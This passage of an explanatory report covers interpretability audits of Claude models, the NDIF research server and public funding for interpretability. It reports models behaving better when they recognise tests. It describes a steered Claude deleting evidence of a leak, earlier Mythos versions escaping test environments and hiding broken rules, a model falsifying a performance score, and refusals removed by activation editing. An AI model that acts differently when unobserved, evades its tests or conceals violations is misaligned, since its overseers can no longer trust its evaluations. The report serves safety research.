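If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new model gives it a 2, setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. The amplified model more often wrote about being tested, and did so earlier, sometimes in situations where the ordinary model had not mentioned a test.

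In the last step, the team steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations that might represent test awareness, one at a time, while it worked through the honeypots. Ten of the directions were SAE features, and the other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering away from any of the 14 made the model write about tests less often, and for some it raised the rate of harmful actions from 0 to as much as 8 or 9%. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features had a smaller effect on test awareness and caused no harmful actions.

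In one honeypot, Claude acts as an assistant that has leaked its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and nobody will record file deletions during an upcoming maintenance period. Without steering, Claude refused to destroy the evidence. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing anything about whether it should.

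Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have taken every available action without considering ethics, or that steering may have damaged its reasoning. The random features were equally strong, which is evidence against general damage. But the team tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect, and the 8 or 9% is the highest of 14 results.

Anthropic stresses that even the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which acted harmfully about 11% of the time. With only 100 honeypots, the difference between the steered model's 9% and Sonnet 4's 11% could easily be due to chance. A test on research sabotage is better evidence of improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few percent. On a test about financial crimes, steering caused no harmful actions.

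The audit affected Anthropic's trust in its tests more than its opinion of the model. The company concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but still judged it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of pre-release testing. The post *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counts 26 pages on model internals, more than any other subsection of the alignment assessment.

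According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the same result suggests that the model learned to recognise a set-up and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. Anthropic argues in the card that the result could occur without strategic deception, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The steering experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict worse behaviour when test awareness falls.

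### Interpretability in later system cards

Anthropic made a more concrete change with its next release, Claude Haiku 4.5, by leaving the full results of one group of honeypots out of the system card. It explained the omission in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many other tests without saying so. The company therefore no longer trusted the results to represent the model's behaviour in real emergencies.

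In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported steering experiments on several kinds of test, including one of biological knowledge. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but had little effect on the other tests. Anthropic accepted that the model might therefore be easier to misuse in practice than its tests suggested. It also offered another explanation, that the model's suspicion of being tested might be part of how it recognizes misuse, and so would also help in real use. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic should have been able to test this second explanation fairly easily.

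None of the bad behaviour that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 affected its decision to release the model. Interpretability also has a limited role in Anthropic's formal process. Separate teams test whether a model has dangerous abilities in biology, computer security and autonomous work, and another team criticises their report. The chief executive and a responsible officer then decide which safety standard applies. Interpretability is mostly used in a different assessment of how the model tends to behave.

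Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Rathod (2026) reports that in about 29% of test transcripts, the model's activations indicated that it was considering whether it was being tested, although it did not write this. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to remain confident in the assessment. It also monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning. Earlier versions of the model had escaped from test environments and covered up broken rules, and Anthropic found that features for concealment and manipulation were active when they did so. Yet *Overview*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, attributes the model's restricted release to its ability in computer security.

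Later cards reported similar findings. In June, Anthropic reported that the activations of Mythos 5 showed that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far but considered the trend worth watching. These findings help developers see what their tests miss, but the Haiku case is the clearest case of developers discarding results.

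### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a few short passages of text. The method suits auditors who do not know in advance what to look for.

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study and does not change. The second, the verbaliser, receives one of its activations and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation ĥ is close to the original h, using the same error that an SAE minimises, ‖h − ĥ‖². In place of the SAE's penalty, a length limit gives the verbaliser fewer than 500 tokens to describe thousands of numbers.

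The team measured progress by how much closer the rebuilt activations were to the originals than the average activation was. For example, if the original is [0.7, 0.1, 0.4], the rebuilt version is [0.6, 0.2, 0.4], and the average is [0.4, 0.4, 0.3], the squared error is 0.02 for the rebuilt version and 0.19 for the average. The score is then 1 − 0.02/0.19, or about 0.89. The real systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

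At first the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers trained it and the reconstructor on answers from Claude Opus 4.5 before the main training began. To get these answers, they showed Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each.

The main training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so they could carry information in a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

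The researchers also edited descriptions of the model's activations to see whether its behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar edits, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model. It then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description had captured a plan, although some of the new lines made little sense.

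The method has already helped explain faults in Claude. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

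In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct sum was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looked like deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before using the tool. They mentioned deception only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much particular features contribute to an answer, supported the first part of this explanation.

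### Are the sentences invented?

The descriptions contain many false statements. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them. Themes are more reliable than details. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser might correctly identify the subject but name a source the passage never mentions. Statements that recur for several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not solve the problem.

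Researchers can check statements about a text by reading it, but they can't check statements about what a model is "thinking" in this way. The verbaliser is a language model and could guess beyond what the activation contains. It also learned its style from an AI that researchers had asked to imagine another model's thoughts, and the team admits that this introduced unknown biases. An invented motive could therefore sound as convincing as a real one. Similar tools also gave AI agents no advantage in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues.

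Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions most carefully on test awareness. They read the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, gives a rate of 16% on a test of destructive coding, where the model never wrote about being tested, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

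With 50 chances per transcript, rare errors add up. If one description in 300 mentioned a test by mistake, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 15% of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary use makes errors on this scale less likely, though ordinary conversations may also prompt fewer mistakes. Experiments that changed the conditions give better evidence. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The team claims only that the measure can compare conditions, not that a 20% rate means the model suspects a test one time in five.

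The researchers also returned to the auditing game. They trained the new tool on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, and gave it to an AI auditor that could not search the training data. The auditor found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is an advance on SAEs, which had needed the incriminating documents.

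The test still helped the auditor, because the researchers read activations from a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for the hidden motive. Tools trained on a later layer revealed some of the odd habits but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Most audits also fail at a 13% success rate. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to work out which report was right. This is a long way from Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, although the test used a planted fault and one set of tools.

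The method would also need about 5 million tokens of output to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, so researchers can read only selected parts. It is better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts than to monitoring all of them.

### Words a model is ready to write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 as a way to read activations that takes less computation. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model writes next or later. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts to get one table of numbers for each layer. They multiply an activation by the table, then apply the model's usual last step for choosing words, to get a ranked list of words that the activation makes more likely. For "The number of legs on the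 animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", though the model writes only "8". When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6".

A list of words is less expressive than a description, but it doesn't depend on a second language model that might make things up. Most of the monitoring examples come from experiments on Claude summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In a pre-release audit, "manipulation" appeared on Opus 4.6's list while the model was falsifying a performance score. The list for a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code included "secretly" and "fraud" even when its code looked normal.

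The lens gave researchers another reason for concern about Sonnet 4.5. When the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmailing an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. It never attempted blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did once researchers switched off internal patterns like these. Anthropic had released the model the year before, so the result came too late to affect the release decision.

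The lens covers only words that form a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Before using it as a monitor, a company would also need to know how often it misses cases or raises false alarms, and a few revealing words in chosen examples do not show this. Even so, outside researchers noticed the method quickly, and Barez and colleagues give it its own section in their survey.

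### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic has published code and tools as well as results. It released the training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained autoencoders for other companies' models. A comment in instagraham's forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists these models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, invited others to contribute. Anthropic also released code for the Jacobian lens and circuit-tracing tools, which produce attribution graphs.

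The release saves outsiders a lot of work. Training the autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, even with the head start. Some outsiders had also reached similar ideas without Anthropic's help. A researcher named Chalnev developed a very similar pair of models at about the same time. Tim Hua, at the research programme MATS, worked on a project like the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiments, using models he and his colleagues had trained to act differently during tests.

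Another comment in instagraham's thread objected that the released versions cover only other companies' models. Outsiders cannot measure unspoken test awareness in Claude, suppress it, or look for the faulty translations in Claude's training data. Even an experiment that needs only text can be hard to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one, but they could not reproduce this through Anthropic's public service. Organisations such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 before release, but Anthropic lists their results under behavioural evidence.

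### Anthropic's audits under the four tests

The methods also work on open-weight models that Anthropic did not build. Natural language autoencoders seem to carry over between differently trained versions of one model, though the team did not study this carefully. The findings about particular Claude models transfer less well. For example, Sonnet 4.5 behaves worse when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, which gives other developers a reason to check their own models but doesn't show how those models behave.

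Anthropic reuses its interpretability work extensively. It has used the same SAE features and steering methods to compare versions of a model, check the honesty of test results and monitor training. It has also drawn on outside knowledge, such as Goodfire's amplification method. Outside Anthropic, people have mostly used its methods for research so far. The sequence fits Kline and Rosenberg's model as well as Tassey's, because the SAEs' failure without the right training data became one of the problems the next tool had to overcome.

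These audits depend on interpretability more than misuse probes do, because a transcript cannot reveal a suspicion that the model never wrote down. One simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a deceptive model might lie, and that an honest one might notice clues it had missed earlier. These are good reasons to doubt its answer, but the team did not compare the two methods. In the auditing game, searching the training data was still the better method whenever the auditor had the right data.

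The weakest point of these audits is outside access. Anthropic chose the tests, built the tools, interpreted the results and decided on the release, so readers have only its word for its figures on Claude. Because Anthropic publishes its methods, others can find flaws in the tools, but not in the audits. If the access that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators includes activations, they could repeat the steering experiments on a new Claude model before its release.

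## The National Deep Inference Fabric and public funding

Anthropic has released much of its interpretability code, but applying it to a large open-weight model still requires machines that can run the model. Each parameter normally takes two bytes of memory, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-equipped university groups use. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models on public machines and lets researchers inspect and change their activations over the internet. "Inference" means running a trained model. Northeastern University in Boston leads the project, with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its director is David Bau, who co-wrote the biochemistry memo.

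### How researchers experiment on a shared model

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. NNsight is a free code library for the programming language Python. Python normally runs each line of a program as soon as it reaches it. Inside a block of code that the researcher marks, NNsight instead records the operations and the points in the model where they should happen. The team calls this record an intervention graph.

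One of the team's examples sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10 at the last word of the prompt "The truth is the". NNsight converts the researcher's request into a small text file and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the model up to that layer, changes the three values, runs the remaining layers and returns whatever the researcher asked to save. With this change, the model writes "lie" instead of "truth".

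An edit can use activations only from earlier points in the model. For example, an edit at layer 16 can use activations from layer 10 but not from layer 20, because layer 20 depends on layer 16 and the calculation would be circular.

The parameters stay on the server, and the researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, so many people can share one copy. If twenty researchers each loaded Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines, they would need at least 220 processors instead of eleven. NDIF also keeps users' experiments separate, so one person's edits do not affect another's results.

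Sending the code to the model also saves time. An older system called Petals keeps the researcher's code on the researcher's own computer and sends activations back and forth. If a layer computes 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 1,000-token prompt produces 20 megabytes at that layer. The connection in the team's tests carried about 60 megabytes a second, so each transfer would take a third of a second. Changing 100 layers one at a time would need 200 transfers, which would take more than a minute. In the tests, NDIF and Petals ran a model about equally fast, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

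The team also timed activation patching on NDIF and on an ordinary research cluster. In this common experiment, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the answer. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, communication took more time than NDIF saved.

### Budget, models and users

NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the government had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award record lists no other funding. The total public cost is probably higher, because NDIF uses machines from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois that belongs to NSF's computing programme.

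In June 2026 NDIF had 32 processors, according to its *Cracking open AI's black box*. It kept the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 ready to use, with Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 on standby. Users could also request other models, including OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. NDIF's programmers were still updating the server and NNsight in May 2026, two years into the project's grant.

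However, the models NDIF offered were getting old. Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, while Goodfire was studying Kimi K3 in the autumn of 2026. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The eight processors in NDIF's strongest machine have about 1.1 terabytes in total, so that machine could run only a compressed version of such a model.

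Researchers and teachers who work in the US or have a collaborator there can use the machines for free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware. A web page called Workbench lets people run some experiments without writing code. NDIF also runs training with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight on its front page, but lists only 32 on its page of research using the facility, most likely because many groups ran the NNsight library on their own machines. The conference abstract *NDIF* mentions research on how models represent concepts across languages, process sentences, and reason about people's beliefs. This research contributes to science, but none of it is a safety tool.

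### NDIF as infratechnology

NNsight is a shared research tool of the kind Tassey calls infratechnology. It does well on separability because it works with any network built in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks. An intervention graph is also a precise record of an experiment, so one group can publish the file and another can repeat the experiment exactly. This works only if both groups use the same model, since the numbers that identify the three neurons in the "lie" example would be useless for any other.

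Reuse is wide among researchers but much weaker among working safety tools. The test of dependence compares NDIF with its alternative, another code library on a private machine, which works well for small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NNsight and three rival libraries took similar times to change activations in most of their tests, and they advise researchers with their own machines to choose by convenience. They also say that a laboratory with high-end processors can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. NDIF is therefore most useful to groups without such equipment and to anyone studying larger models.

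Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that researchers need this help because they mostly study weak models. For 184 interpretability papers, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored under 40%. But the cost of computing can't be the whole explanation, because by late 2023 models that scored far better could fit on a single processor. Some researchers probably chose older models because others had already studied them, and a public server won't change that. The conference abstract reuses the same 184 papers, so it does not show whether NDIF has narrowed the gap.

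The most expensive shared materials come from companies. Meta and DeepSeek paid to train the models that NDIF keeps ready to use, and companies paid for large dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, which Neuronpedia displays online. Code libraries cost much less and come from various sources. Bau wrote one of the alternatives to NNsight, and charitable funders including Open Philanthropy supported some of the people who built NNsight. Public money for NDIF therefore makes privately funded models easier to use, but NDIF depends on companies continuing to publish them.

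### Tracing behaviour to training data

Most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters without the training data, which NDIF cannot supply. Researchers can therefore see what a model computes but not which training examples led it to do so. The non-profit Ai2 publishes both for its Olmo models, along with versions saved during training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests. Goodfire used this material in a study that Ai2 described in September 2026.

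The study examined preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and labels one of each pair as better. If a prompt asks for dangerous instructions as part of a story, and the better answer supplies them while the worse one refuses, the pair teaches the model to comply, even though the labeller may only have meant to reward good storytelling. Ai2's dataset, Dolci, contains hundreds of thousands of examples, so nobody can read them all and work out what they will teach together.

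Goodfire developed predictive data debugging, a method for predicting, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or weaken. Preference training had made Olmo more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, especially fictional or hypothetical ones. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in the Dolci dataset that rewarded compliance and penalised refusal. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem while keeping the other improvements.

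The method also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but another unexpected change could be dangerous. A language model told to search Dolci for pairs that reward harmful compliance might have found the first problem, but the fish stories would have been much harder to search for. Researchers could find out how much Goodfire's method adds by giving a language model the same data and asking it to predict what training would change.

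As Tassey would hope, a non-profit publishes the costly inputs, and a company uses them to develop a method it can later apply for paying customers. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire and the University of California San Diego, says the open pipeline let the team change one component and measure the effect instead of guessing.

### Two proposals for public support

Bau and colleagues wrote their memo in March 2025 for the officials drafting the US government's AI Action Plan. They asked for sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, dedicated computers for interpretability research, and a working group on interpretability standards at NIST, the federal measurement agency. Bau runs NDIF, so he would benefit directly from the first request.

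Their most ambitious idea is a standard for access to closed models. A developer would keep its parameters and training data secret but let outsiders run their own code next to the model, as NDIF does with open ones. The developer could monitor the outsiders' activity and limit how much data they downloaded. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a user would need more than two years to download data equal in size to Llama 3.1 405B's parameters. This is only a rough guide to the protection, because a competitor might build a useful imitation from much less data. The four authors also want stable and neutral terms for businesses that build on this access, which would benefit Goodfire, where one of them works.

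*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, written by a policy fellow and published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a broader programme. It recommends that the government make interpretability a priority in its research plan and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. Federal agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. The agencies would look for security weaknesses in AI systems meant for high-stakes uses, and the interpretability groups would help fix them.

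The third recommendation is that agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. When comparing prices, an agency could add an amount for the risk of not knowing how a system works. Suppose one system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. If the agency adds 15% to the first price for the extra risk, it becomes $11.5 million, and the more interpretable system is the cheaper choice. The fellow concedes that this needs a way to rank systems by interpretability, which nobody has yet. Until someone develops one, a company could present any attractive diagram of its model as evidence of interpretability.

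### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The Trump administration published the plan in July 2025. Under the plan, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, was to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with help from NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, these subjects were also to get priority in the next national research plan, as the policy fellow had wanted. Breaking Defense reports that several departments were to run "AI Hackathons" with outside experts. The overlap with the memos doesn't show that either one influenced the plan, because others had made similar requests for years.

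| Proposal | Who made it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Money for interpretability research | Both | Ordered a DARPA-led programme, which became AI Forge |
| Priority in the national research plan | Federation of American Scientists | Adopted in the AI Action Plan |
| Interpretability standards group at NIST | Bau and colleagues | Asked NIST and CAISI for guidance on testing AI in general |
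| Computers reserved for interpretability | Bau and colleagues | Offers general AI computing through a pilot that began in 2024 |
| Agreements to find and fix security weaknesses | Federation of American Scientists | Planned hackathons with outside experts |
| Preference for interpretable systems in purchasing | Federation of American Scientists | Included nothing under the plan's heading on interpretability |

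The computing pilot in the table is the National AI Research Resource, which the House Science Committee (2026) describes as a way to give researchers and teachers computing power and data for their own AI experiments. Anyone in AI can apply, not only interpretability researchers.

DARPA and NSF announced the new programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the plan. DARPA (2026) says the programme will complement commercial work by concentrating on basic research "unique to national security needs", and hopes to reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest. Tassey makes almost the same argument for public support of generic technology, although AI Forge's focus on national security leaves out some problems that matter to ordinary users.

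AI Forge was still at an early stage that month. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, reports that the agencies had listed 15 research challenges and were asking universities for information until 22 June. According to Granted AI, the agencies had not named the non-profit organisation that would manage the programme. Griffin puts individual projects at $750,000 to $3 million, but he writes for a company that helps people apply for grants, so the figures need confirmation. At those prices, one project for each challenge would cost $11 million to $45 million in total, and only some of the challenges concern interpretability.

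Goodfire's funding round of February 2026 raised $150 million, almost 17 times NSF's four-year grant to NDIF. The two sums pay for different things. Silicon Valley Daily reports that Goodfire meant to spend its money on research, its next product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences, and its investors expect a return. Nobody has separated the money for general research from the money for products. Even if general research received only a tenth of the round, that would be $15 million, more than NSF's four-year grant to NDIF.

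Charitable funders also support the field, including some work that neither companies nor agencies have prioritised. Schmidt Sciences has a programme for academics and non-profits in which one group of teams makes models deceptive and the other tries to detect the deception without knowing in advance what to look for. This is similar to Anthropic's auditing game, but people outside the AI companies can take part. It would produce the kind of independent comparison that most of Goodfire's and Anthropic's claims lack.

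### Would companies have paid anyway?

Given these private sums, one objection is that public money only replaces what companies would have spent. This objection is strongest against tax credits. Suppose a company already spends $100 million a year on interpretability, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $105 million. The government would pay $21 million and get $5 million of extra research. A grant to a university with no other source of money is less likely to fund research that would have happened anyway, although the government then has to choose the projects.

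By 2021, three years before NSF funded NDIF, Anthropic had built Garçon, a private system that let its staff inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. Garçon lets each user run any code, which makes it unsafe for users to share one copy of a model, so each user needs a separate copy. A rich company can afford this, but a public service with many users can't. NDIF's engineers solved the problem of sharing a copy safely, which Anthropic had less reason to work on.

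Companies sell access to outsiders, as Goodfire did with Ember and now does with Silico. A company can close such a service or change its terms whenever it stops being good business. This suggests the market would have provided something like NDIF for paying customers, but probably not a free and stable service for students.

Universities also train people whom companies later hire. Thomas Fel spent two years studying vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute before he left for Goodfire, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Open Philanthropy supported Samuel Marks's work on the NNsight paper, and he later led the paper on Anthropic's auditing game. Companies gain from training that others paid for, a spillover of the kind Arrow described. It is hard to say how much of this training would have happened without grants aimed at interpretability, since universities train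 machine-learning researchers anyway.

NSF could learn more about the value of the grant, at little cost, by asking the teams behind the 32 papers what they would have done without NDIF, as NIST asked companies about its own projects. A team that studied an 8-billion-parameter model could probably have managed, but one that studied Llama 3.1 405B might have had to give up or pick a smaller model. The answers would be guesses, but they would be more informative than a count of papers.

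### Access to the most capable models

Another objection is that public research can't reach the models that matter most. NDIF hosts no closed models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They say companies could adopt the same system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. OpenAI has instead given a few outside assessors access, each under a separate contract.

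Companies have reasons besides secrecy to refuse. Someone who can edit a model's activations can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, as Arditi's team showed with chat models. This adds little risk with an open-weight model, because anyone with enough hardware can already do it. But if a service like NDIF hosted a more capable closed model, it could let the public bypass safeguards they can't otherwise remove. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that users could exploit a model's weaknesses.

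A developer could address part of this by checking users and filtering the model's answers. But the developer would then decide who may study its model, whereas Bau and colleagues want entrepreneurs to be able to innovate without asking permission. They also refer to "qualified researchers" in their memo, at least for the public computers. The standard would probably have to settle for a closed list of approved people, and the main question would be whether the companies or a neutral body like NIST chose them.

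Supporters of public funding can also argue that open models are enough for much of the work. Google's probe designs and Anthropic's auditing methods worked on both open and closed models, so a university can develop a method on an open model and leave companies to apply it to their own. The argument is weaker for audits, because the public wants to know about one particular model, and research on Llama cannot show whether Claude recognises when it is being tested.

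### Safer or more capable models

Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry, that interpretability research may help developers build more capable systems and that companies like to fund it for this reason. If so, public money could speed up the development it is supposed to make safer. Others reply that nobody has yet shown a major capability gain that depended on interpretability, and that researchers choose the field because its projects are well defined and give quick results. Interpretability could still greatly influence how engineers think about networks, but this would be very hard to measure.

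Goodfire hopes for such gains. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, compares AI today to "steam engines before thermodynamics". Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century without thermodynamics, so by that analogy progress in AI may not need interpretability. But thermodynamics later helped engineers design much better engines, so understanding AI might eventually bring large gains.

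The US government does not regard this as a problem. Bau and colleagues put "AI dominance" in their title, and DARPA wants systems that are "as secure and reliable as they are capable". Tools meant for safety can serve both purposes. A method for finding the training examples that made Olmo more willing to help with harmful requests might also find the ones that made it better at mathematics.

If research makes models much more useful, companies have a strong reason to pay for it, so public money is likely to be unnecessary, as well as risky because it may advance capabilities. If the research mainly reveals faults in models, companies have less to gain and the case for public money is better. NSF makes a similar distinction when it justifies its 2026 budget for basic AI research by the need to look beyond "near-term market forces". By this standard, shared tests for monitors and independent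 audits deserve public money more than general methods for improving models do. NDIF falls somewhere in between, because the same server can run either kind of experiment.
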